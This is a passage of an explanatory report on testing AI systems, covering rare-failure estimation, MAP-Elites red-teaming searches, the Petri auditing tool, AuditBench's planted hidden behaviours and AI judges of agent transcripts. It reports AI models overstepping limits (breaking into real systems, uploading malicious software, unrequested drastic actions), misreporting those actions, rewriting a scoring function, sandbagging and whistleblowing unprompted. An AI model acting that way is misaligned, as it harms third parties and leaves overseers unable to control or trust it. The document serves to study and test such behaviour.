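Importance sampling has worked best in tests of automated vehicles. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) simulated ordinary traffic but trained the surrounding cars to make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Suppose real drivers cut in sharply at one in 10,000 such moments, and the simulated ones do so at one in ten. A crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues changed only a few manoeuvres, because these weights multiply with each change and hundreds of changes would make the estimated crash rate extremely erratic.

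The simulated drivers have to learn which moments matter, which is hard because most moments are uneventful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues removed these moments from the training data. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), using only safety-critical data lets test vehicles encounter more rare events in less time. Feng and colleagues tested an automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks and reported that their method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. If the same speed-up applied to fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

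This was possible because recordings of real traffic show how often drivers make each manoeuvre, which gives P(x) for the weights, and because a crash is easy to define, so a simulator can detect one without a fallible judge.

Even for driving, the traffic distribution is only partly known. Results from accelerated testing are unbiased with respect to the traffic model, which may differ from real roads. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes an accurate simulator as a prerequisite for accelerated testing and notes that people might drive differently around automated vehicles.

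### Which conditions hold for language models

Mathematics problems made from templates meet both conditions. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) filled each of nine templates with different names and numbers to make about 100,000 problems. Every problem was equally likely, and a program could check the answers. Their method records which names and numbers appear in failures, samples those more often, and repeats. In one template, about 82% of failures by the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs as this method to reach the same precision.

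That was the largest saving, and in one of the less favourable settings the saving was less than fourfold. The title refers to 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000, but most of the estimated failure rates were between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure, so the method remains unproven for the rarest failures.

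A chatbot's traffic is harder to describe, because a developer can sample past conversations but has no formula for the probability of a particular one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays recent conversations with a new model and counts the failures. For 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, the predicted rates typically differed from the later real ones by a factor of 1.5. But the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day if users sent 2.5 billion messages. To measure rarer failures with importance sampling, the developer could group conversations by type and estimate each group's share, as in the refund example. Those shares will change after release, as users change their habits and attackers deliberately change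 what they send.

Another option is to sample prompts from an invented distribution. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, turn random numbers into strings of tokens, so they know exactly how often each prompt should occur. They keep the prompts with the most extreme answers, vary them, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth, three rounds reach the most extreme one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 write excessively long answers. But the estimates changed substantially when they used a different way of generating prompts, and they warn that the results don't show how common the behaviour is in real use.

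Failure is easier to define for some behaviours than for others. A program can detect an answer that is too long or a refund above 100 as reliably as a simulator detects a crash. For dishonesty or bad medical advice, the developer needs a judge, and importance sampling can magnify the judge's mistakes. In the refund example, an ordinary conversation has about 1,000 times the weight of one with a legal threat. A single false alarm on an ordinary conversation would raise the estimated failure rate from one in 100,000 to nearly 70 in 100,000, so the developer would have to check every reported high-weight failure by hand.

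## Searching automatically for a wide range of failures

Importance sampling works when the developer already knows roughly where the failures lie. To discover new kinds of failure, the developer needs a search that generates its own tests. Repeatedly altering the worst failure found so far tends to produce many versions of the same failure. Quality-diversity search instead divides a behaviour space into cells, keeps the best example found in each (here, the most severe failure), and alters the stored examples to make new ones.

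### MAP-Elites on a small grid

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described the best-known method of this kind, MAP-Elites. They had engineering problems in mind, such as finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The user chooses a score and a few features, then divides each feature into ranges to form a grid. The algorithm has five steps:

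1. Make some random examples, score them, and put each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and alter the example in it.
3. Score the new example and work out which cell it belongs in.
4. Store it if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the example already there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the developer of the refund agent sorts customers' messages into cells by topic and length, and a judge scores the severity of each result from 0 to 1. The first two messages are a short one about billing, which scores 0.2, and a long one about returns, which scores 0.4. The algorithm lengthens the billing message to medium length, and the new version scores 0.3 and goes into an empty cell. It then changes the topic of the long returns message to delivery. The result scores only 0.1, but the algorithm stores it because its cell is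 also empty. Altering the delivery message then produces another long returns message, which scores 0.7 and replaces the earlier one. The last attempt is another medium-length billing message, which the algorithm discards because it scores 0.2 and its cell already holds one that scored 0.3.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.2 | 0.3 | empty |
| Delivery | empty | empty | 0.1 |
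| Returns | empty | empty | 0.7 |

Six tests have filled four of the nine cells, so coverage is 44%. The most severe failure came from altering a nearly harmless message that a search for the single worst failure would have discarded. Mouret and Clune expected such indirect routes to help, and they cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better examples in each cell than separate searches did.

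The grid doesn't show why a cell is empty. There may be no example that fits it, just as physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight, or the search may have failed to produce one.

### MAP-Elites for language models

Randomly changing the letters of a prompt would mostly produce gibberish, so *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite prompts instead. The method picks a stored prompt and a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. One model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and the model under test answers the new prompt. A third model, the judge, compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the method keeps whichever prompt led to the less safe answer.

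The main grid had ten categories of risk and ten styles of request, for a total of 100 cells. After 2,000 rounds, between 92% and 98% of the stored prompts led to unsafe answers on the four models tested, according to GPT-4. In a harmless variant, the method looked for trivia questions that a small model would get wrong, on a grid of topic, question word and length. Reusing stored questions helped modestly, filling 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch.

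A full grid can still lack variety, because the categories overlap and nearly the same prompt can occupy many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore rejected rewrites too similar to the original, which removed about 24% of them. Without this filter, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but similarity among the prompts, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

The count also depends on the judge. In a separate cybersecurity experiment, an automatic classifier marked all 100 cells as successes for each of four models, but human experts agreed with only 80% to 94% of those labels.

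An experiment on retraining provides the best argument for repeating such a search. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of prompts against one model and used 12 of them to train it to refuse. On the 300 prompts in the other three archives, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the retrained model then reached a 39% success rate. A developer who only reran tests from the earlier searches would have thought the problem almost solved.

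### Gains over random testing

Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025), in *Diverse Prompts*, compared MAP-Elites with random search for prompts that help a model answer well. They ran each method 28 times, once for each combination of four models and seven tasks. The grid grouped prompts by how many worked examples they contained and how many reasoning steps they asked for. It apparently had 25 cells, since every coverage figure is a multiple of 4%. MAP-Elites covered over 60% of the grid with high-performing prompts in 21 of its 28 runs, and random search did so in 6.

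Only seven of the 28 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and all seven were on the same two tasks. The standard for a high performer was also low, at more than 55% accuracy on 50 questions. Most tasks had two possible answers, and a prompt that performed at chance on those would meet the standard about 24% of the time.

On a logical deduction task, both methods found high-performing prompts for exactly 20% of the grid's cells with each of the four models. MAP-Elites found prompts for at least 84% of the cells, but only prompts without worked examples performed well. The other 80% of cells may contain no high-performing prompts for any search to find.

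*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped failures on a much finer grid of 625 cells. It compared MAP-Elites with random prompts and with PAIR, a simpler search in which a language model keeps refining a prompt towards a single goal. Each method had 15,000 queries. The table gives the share of cells that each method filled, then the share in which it found a failure with a severity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

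| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63%, 59% | 36%, 23% | 72%, 0% |
| PAIR | 61%, 47% | 63%, 12% | 59%, 0% |
| Random prompts | 5%, 5% | 1%, 0.5% | 9%, 0% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites but found failures in half as many. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than it did on either of the other models, but it found no failure above the threshold. The share of filled cells is therefore a poor measure of how many failures a search has found.

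The advantage over random prompts is probably exaggerated. 15,000 prompts spread evenly over 625 cells would average 24 per cell and leave almost none empty. The random prompts reached only 33 cells on Llama-3-8B, so nearly all must have been alike on the two features. A random generator that deliberately varied those features might have done much better. The difference between 63% and 61% on that model also means little, since results can vary widely between runs. In a smaller experiment on Llama 4 Maverick, coverage averaged 24% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

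### What 63% is a share of

Munshi and colleagues chose the two axes of their grid, which are how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority its writer claims. MAP-Elites filled 63% of the combinations of these two properties, which does not mean it covered 63% of Llama's behaviour. The grid has no axis for language, topic or length. It also has none for the number of turns, because every test was a single message. The researchers acknowledge that a two-dimensional view loses information and that failures probably vary in more dimensions.

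Even the two chosen axes are less exact than they look. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on each axis. Each of the 25 divisions is only 0.04 wide, and it is hard to say what would make one request 44% indirect and another 48%.

Adding the missing axes quickly makes the grid too large to fill:

| Axes, with 25 divisions each | Cells | Most that 15,000 tests could fill |
|---|---|---|
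| 1 | 25 | 100% |
| 2 | 625 | 100% |
| 3 | 15,625 | 96% |
| 4 | 390,625 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 9.8 million | 0.15% |
| 8 | about 150 billion | 0.00001% |

If Munshi and colleagues had also sorted the same prompts for Llama by a third feature, each of the 394 filled cells would have split into 25 smaller cells, and the prompts could have filled between one and all 25 of these. Coverage could therefore have been anywhere from 2.5% to 63%, depending on how much the prompts varied on the new feature, even though the tests and the model would have been the same.

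Using fewer divisions only delays the problem. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) consider eight features with five values each, which again makes 390,625 combinations. At five seconds per test, trying each combination once would take more than 22 days.

MAP-Elites can also use Voronoi cells instead of a regular grid, an alternative mentioned in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018). The designer spreads a number of centres through the space, and each example belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. The designer can then keep 625 cells however many features there are. But with more features, each cell covers a wider range of behaviour, and the algorithm still keeps only one example from it.

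### What a filled archive can certify

Developers might hope that finding and repairing failures in 96% of the cells makes the worst remaining failure correspondingly mild. Shihab and Afrin proved that it doesn't, in their study of attacks on models that score reasoning steps. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- Visiting coverage is the share of cells in which the search has scored at least one valid test.
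- Exploit coverage is the share in which it has found a confirmed failure.
- Repair coverage is the share for which, after a repair, the developer has a valid upper limit on the severity of any failure that remains.

Repair coverage is the hardest to establish. If a new search finds no failures in a cell, that is evidence that the repair worked, but the search may have missed one. Training the model on one example from a cell doesn't show that the whole cell is safe.

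Exploit coverage can also mislead because it doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Shihab and Afrin's search found failures in 40% of the cells for one scoring model, and the worst raised the score for a wrong answer by 0.294. For another model, it found failures in every cell, but the worst raised the score by only 0.005.

To see what repair coverage can guarantee, let ρ be the share of repaired cells and suppose no failure in them has a severity above ε. Let U be the highest severity in the other cells, including any new harm that the repair caused there. Then

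average of the cells' worst severities ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × U,

share of cells with a severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ,

worst severity anywhere ≤ the larger of ε and U.

As long as U is above ε, the first two limits fall as the developer repairs more cells, but the third doesn't contain ρ. To prove that no better formula exists, suppose 100 cells each start with a severity of 1 and the developer repairs 99 of them perfectly. The last cell still has a severity of 1, so the worst case hasn't improved. The same argument works for any number of cells and any share below 100%, so a covered fraction alone can't guarantee any reduction in the worst case.

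Shihab and Afrin illustrated this with an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the worst was 1. They ran MAP-Elites on the grid and set the severity of every cell it reached to 0.0167.

| Tests | Cells repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

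Between 500 and 1,000 tests, the search reached about 155 more cells, but not the worst one. At 96% coverage, about 23 cells were still unreached, and the worst of them had a severity of 0.62. By the first formula, the average was then at most 0.96 × 0.0167 + 0.04 × 0.62, or about 0.04. A developer who reported only the average would have missed a failure 15 times as severe as that average.

The severities were invented, so these figures don't show how quickly the worst case falls for a real model. The proof doesn't depend on them. As in the earlier bound, a guarantee about the worst case requires a covering radius and a Lipschitz constant. In the real archive, which had five types of attack at five strengths, the covering radius was as large after checking the 20 most important cells as after checking five, because at least one type of attack still hadn't been checked.

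Shihab and Afrin also found that MAP-Elites was unnecessary on a grid this small. With the same 45 tests per problem, random testing and trying every cell in turn each found failures in 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites. A search for the single worst failure found failures in less than 20%. Training on randomly chosen attacks also repaired the model at least as well as training on the MAP-Elites archive. They therefore claim only that the archive is a useful record for auditors, because it shows which combinations the search has tried and what it found in each. MAP-Elites is more likely to help on grids like the one with 625 cells, where trying every cell takes more tests.

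### Searching without fixed axes

Some researchers let a language model choose the categories. In *EliteReplay* (2026), which collects varied solutions for training a model, a labelling model lists the approaches that might work for each question. The search then aims for approaches that have no stored solution yet. The categories can vary from question to question, so nobody has to design one grid for all of them. But an approach that the labelling model doesn't list has no cell, and the same is true of a feature that a human designer forgets.

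In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model works out which features of a robot's movements to vary. But the researchers compared methods by measuring coverage in a space that experts had designed by hand. Experts therefore still decided what counted as variety in the results, although they no longer guided the search.

Another approach drops the axes and groups similar texts into "species". In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested this on a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts, using two measures of similarity. The first compares numerical summaries of the texts' meanings, and the second uses a model that predicts whether each text implies the other. With the same nominal threshold and grouping rule, the first measure gave 89 species and the second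 gave 10.

The threshold mattered even more. With the first measure and a slightly different grouping rule, the number of species changed as follows:

| Largest difference that still links two prompts | Species |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 237 |
| 0.10 | 167 |
| 0.15 | 83 |
| 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 1 |

The number falls so fast because the rule links prompts in chains. If prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three join the same species even if A and C have little in common. With the settings Shelar and Desell chose for their later experiments, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off topic for their species under the first measure and 81% under the second. The first measure is clearly better for this purpose, but the researchers could tell only because they had separately checked the prompts' topics, and sorting by topic is also a choice somebody made.

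More species didn't reliably improve the search. In new searches of 2,000 tests each, one version ended with a median of 55 species and another with 2, yet their 50 best prompts had the same median score. In every version, the best prompts also became more alike over time.

A search can reward novelty instead of using categories. Sorokin and colleagues keep an archive of past failures and reward each new test for the severity of its result and its distance from the nearest archived failure. They also regularly replace tests that don't produce failures with new ones that are either random or as far as possible from the archive. They ran over a million tests on five applications, including assistants that recommend restaurants to drivers or control a car's windows and lights. Guided search found substantially more failures than random testing in nearly all configurations. Adding the novelty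 reward reduced the number of failures found but widened the range of failure types on all five applications.

That wider range is relative to guided search without the novelty reward. Random testing is harder to beat on variety because it doesn't tend to return to the same weakness. The earlier version of the system, *STELLAR* (2026), had no novelty reward, and random testing occasionally came close to its range of failures, mostly on weaker models that fail easily. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were harder to find, *STELLAR* covered the widest range, up to 98% of the groups of failures.

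Novelty search still depends on how someone defines distance, as Mouret and Clune pointed out in 2015. Sorokin and colleagues measure the distance between the texts of the tests, and their search can only combine features from a list they wrote. Such a measure would probably place a request and its past-tense rewording close together. The search would then give the rewording almost no reward for novelty, even if the model refused one and answered the other.

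All these methods still need the designer to choose a rule for when two failures are different, but they move that choice from the axes to a labelling model, a threshold or a measure of distance. This can help, since a measure of text similarity may pick up differences that nobody thought to make into an axis. Comparing the model's answers as well as the prompts would tie the rule more closely to the model's behaviour, and might separate the two wordings in the past-tense example. But Shelar and Desell note that such a rule depends on the model under test and on the judge, so the categories could change whenever the developer updated either one.

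## AI agents that design and run tests

Quality-diversity searches mostly alter single messages, but an auditing agent can run a whole conversation. It invents a setting, plays every role except that of the model under test, and changes its approach when that model refuses. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), in October 2025.

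### How an audit with Petri works

Suppose the developer of the refund agent wants to know whether customers can pressure it into breaking the rules. An audit has six steps:

1. Someone writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario that the auditing agent expands into a full test. For example: "Play a customer who claims to be a lawyer and wants a refund outside the policy."
2. A language model, the auditor, makes a plan. It writes the standing instructions for the refund agent and invents the tools that the scenario needs, such as an order database.
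3. The auditor plays the customer. When the refund agent looks up an order, the auditor also makes up what the database returns.
4. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try another. It can also write the first words of the refund agent's reply and let the agent continue from there.
5. A second language model, the judge, scores the transcript on several scales, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
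6. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Petri carries out steps 2 to 5 for many seeds in parallel. Without it, researchers have to write the fake emails and documents, build the tools, run the models and read the transcripts themselves. Anthropic says Petri cuts the hands-on work of testing one hypothesis to minutes.

Rewinding reduces the number of exchanges needed to explore long conversations. If an auditor wants to try six versions of a decisive request that comes in the tenth exchange, six separate conversations take 60 exchanges. Rewinding to the end of the ninth exchange each time takes 15, nine for the shared beginning and six for the endings. As with any search that targets failures, though, the share of transcripts that go wrong doesn't measure how often conversations go wrong in real use.

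### What the audits have covered

Anthropic tried the first version on 14 models with 111 seed scenarios, which covered behaviours such as deception, power-seeking, resistance to being shut down and cooperation with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the results provisional because 111 scenarios are too few to explore many unusual cases and current models have limits as auditors.

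The most interesting result concerned whistleblowing. Some models, given broad access to a fictional company's files and permission to act on their own, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic had described this behaviour in an earlier report, but Petri made follow-up experiments easy. Researchers changed one part of the scenario at a time and found that models reported less often when they had less autonomy, when the company's leaders weren't involved and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Models sometimes tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy, which suggests that they were partly responding to the story's familiar pattern. A fixed suite could have included the original scenario, but it would have included the candy version only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

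Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. They include collusion between several AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Two auditors from different companies each ran every scenario once on each model, which gave 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. The researchers also read transcripts and noticed a pattern of Grok 4 taking drastic actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary.

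Petri 3.0 separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify each independently, and has an add-on that makes scenarios more realistic. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would regard its results as neutral. The UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

The third version also includes Bloom, which generates many tests of one chosen behaviour. A developer can run Petri once to look for worrying behaviours, then use Bloom to study the few that matter most. This is easier than using Petri to test every scenario thoroughly. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs of a scenario, two runs have a 2% chance of showing it, while about 300 runs have a 95% chance. Running all 181 scenarios in Petri's default suite 300 times each would produce more than 54,000 transcripts.

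Anthropic's audits are larger but have a similar design. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's procedure, describes 2,300 sessions per model, again two for each of about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes tens of thousands of transcripts from all its alignment tests, and hundreds of transcripts read by experts. So people read roughly one transcript in a hundred, and the work still took many person-days.

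The same document reports thin coverage of very long tasks and of scenarios with several agents. It also describes an inherent limitation of behavioural tests, which is that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of audits could characterise them well. The rule of three supports this, because even if all 2,300 sessions were independent samples of real use, finding no failures would only put the failure rate below about 0.13%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, as many as 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had affected the model's choices.

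### Who decides what to test

People wrote the seeds in all these audits. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, draw on real incidents and other research, try drafts on a few models, and then read the transcripts and revise. The auditor fills in the details of a scenario and adapts to the target's replies, but it rarely moves to a subject that no seed mentions.

Other systems automate part of this choice. In automated capability discovery, which Lu, Hu and Clune proposed in 2025, one language model invents tasks for another, looks at the results, and uses the record of earlier tasks to propose new ones. AutoBencher, a 2024 system from Stanford University, searches for topics on which a model does badly and writes questions about them. The model that writes the questions can consult reference documents that the tested model doesn't see, so its answer key is more reliable than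 one written from memory. This works for history or chemistry, where such documents exist, but not for judgements such as whether the refund agent was too pushy with a grieving customer.

The choice of scenarios mattered in incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026. In four cases, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

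Anthropic later recreated some elements of the incidents. In an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. If the audit had included a simulation like this, two runs would have had about a 96% chance of exposing the problem. The audit missed it because nobody had thought to test an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Each run in the incidents also involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic's audits cover long tasks thinly.

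### Testing the auditors with planted behaviours

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether the model has no serious flaws or the auditor missed one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training known flaws into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, appear only in particular contexts.

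They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and was told that the model had a planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess matched the planted behaviour.

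| What the agent could use in addition to plain chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri with its default seeds | 30.9% |
| One of three unusual ways of prompting, which the agent had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Varied prefilling (forcing the first words of the reply) | 51.6% |
| Varied user sampling (making the model write the user's next message) | 53.2% |
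| Varied text completion (giving the model raw text to continue) | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools used prompting methods that hadn't helped when the agent applied them itself. In these tools, a second language model wrote a diverse set of prompts, ran them all and returned the answers, which made up for the agent's lack of initiative. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often forced words that the model being tested would probably have written anyway.

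User sampling, a tool that makes the model write users' messages, can uncover a narrow behaviour through the variety of users it produces. One model was kinder to Anthropic's researchers, but the agent rarely noticed this with plain chat because it had no reason to claim to work there. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who mentioned working at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

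However, the 58.0% success rate depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. On models trained with documents, varied text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. The four groups have 14 models each, so the average for models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. Text completion works well on the document-trained models because they learned from 40,000 documents about their own behaviour, and continuing raw text can reproduce their contents. Developers are unlikely to train a real model on thousands of descriptions of its hidden flaw. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

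### How default seeds confined the search

Adding Petri's transcripts lowered the agent's success rate by 4.6 percentage points, even though the agent could still chat with the model. That difference is only about twice its standard error, even if we treat all the runs as independent. The changes for individual behaviours were much larger. The agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 17 of 64 runs with plain chat and 41 of 64 with Petri's transcripts. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 of 64 to 37.

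Petri had run 106 seeds on each model, and the agent received the 50 transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Many of the default seeds involve dramatic opportunities for sabotage, where a model that quietly promotes itself in the summaries it writes would probably produce few striking transcripts. Agents that read summaries of these transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat. In half of those runs, they used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with plain chat almost never raised.

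This result is stronger evidence against relying on the default seeds than against Petri itself, because Petri's developers intend users to write seeds for their own purposes and the experiment used Petri's first version. A fairer test of whether Petri can find mild behaviours would include seeds about everyday requests. The result does show that a list of test ideas can narrow an auditor's attention, even when the auditor is free to ignore the list.

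Some agents failed after they had found good evidence. One model became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy even though Petri's summaries described it directly. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agents then asked general questions about coding and puzzles. More tests wouldn't have helped these agents much, because they had already seen the evidence they needed.

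### What the success rates say about real audits

An audit is easier when the agent knows that something is wrong. If it finds nothing unusual in the first hour, it has good reason to continue, whereas in an ordinary audit there may be nothing to find. Being allowed ten guesses also helps, because the agent can include common suspicions such as flattery and self-promotion with little evidence, but in practice someone would have to investigate all ten.

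Repeating the audit is less useful than the averages suggest, because success depended strongly on the behaviour. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of 16 runs would almost certainly succeed. But on one set of models, the agent with plain chat identified opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. A developer who ran those 16 audits would have 160 guesses, and the right one might appear only once. With tools that produced varied prompts, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, which would make the right guess much easier to pick out.

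Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, which could make a planted behaviour easier to detect than one that emerges gradually from ordinary training. But they also trained their models to resist confession, and a natural flaw may have no such protection. They confirmed that each model showed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama model in scenarios designed to bring it out. A natural failure that occurs once in a million conversations would be much harder to find.

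Haiku 4.5 was also a small model even at the time of the experiment, and far stronger auditors are now available. A stronger model would probably use its tools better and draw more accurate conclusions, so the 35.5% is a poor estimate of what auditors can do today. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to need elaborate tools less as they improve. Whether a stronger auditor would think of more subjects on its own is less certain. Anthropic had much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 when it audited Mythos 5, and its audit still lacked the scenario that mattered.

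### How reliably AI reads the results

An auditing agent can produce thousands of transcripts overnight, which then have to be judged. *MALT* (2025), a collection of records of AI agents at work, can be used to measure how well language models judge such transcripts. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, labelled the records by hand for behaviours including reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than the model can).

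When a judge gives each record a suspicion score, lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms. METR set the threshold so that 5% of the innocent records triggered an alarm. The best judges then caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour when they could also read the agents' reasoning, where available. Access to the reasoning helped a lot with detecting sandbagging, because an agent that holds back may leave no sign of it in its output, but made little difference for reward hacking, because the cheating is usually visible in the code.

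Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5% rate of false alarms, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that measured its performance so that it would always pass, and every judge flagged this as cheating. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5, which METR had used in 2025, caught 98% of the reward hacking. A year of rapid progress in AI therefore seems to have improved this skill only modestly, at least on these records.

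METR notes that the records also contain few natural examples of misbehaviour and that these lack variety. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging by instructing a model to do badly and then removing the instructions from its recorded reasoning. As in AuditBench, the detection rates may not apply to behaviour that emerges on its own.

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad transcripts, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and reads 100,000 in total:

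| Share of transcripts that are bad | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study, so 40% of the flags were real.

If bad transcripts make up 0.01% of all transcripts, people who read 500 flagged transcripts chosen at random should expect to find 0.9 real failures. Running ten times as many tests would multiply both the real failures and the false alarms by ten, so a random 500 would still contain 0.9 real failures on average. The extra tests help only if the judge can rank real failures near the top of the flagged transcripts, or if people have time to read more of them.

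Adaptive search can increase the share of the judge's flags that are real. If an auditor rewinds and retries until 10% of its transcripts contain a failure, two thirds of the flags are real, even though the judge is no more accurate than before. This advantage disappears if the auditor learns to produce transcripts that the judge flags but that contain no failure. A search keeps whatever scores highest, so it will tend to collect the judge's mistakes along with the target's, much as active testing collected film reviews with wrong labels.

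Estimating an average places smaller demands on the judge. If the judge catches a share s of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, and q is the share that are bad, then

share flagged = s × q + f × (1 − q),

q = (share flagged − f)/(s − f).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a flag rate of 5.85% gives q = 0.0085/0.85, or 1%. The developer can calculate this without knowing which flags are real. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI judges are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The estimate is sensitive to f when failures are rare, so the developer needs to measure f very precisely. If the true rate of false alarms were 5.5%, the same flag rate would mean that only 0.4% of the transcripts were bad.

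### Checking results with ordinary code

For some failures, the developer can avoid the judge's errors altogether. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes AI agents that look for security holes in software. Such holes are rare, and when the researchers asked a language model whether a reported hole was real, it wrongly accepted very many. They instead plant a secret string, too long to guess, where an outsider shouldn't be able to reach it. An agent that returns the string has found a way in, and a simple program can confirm that the string is correct.

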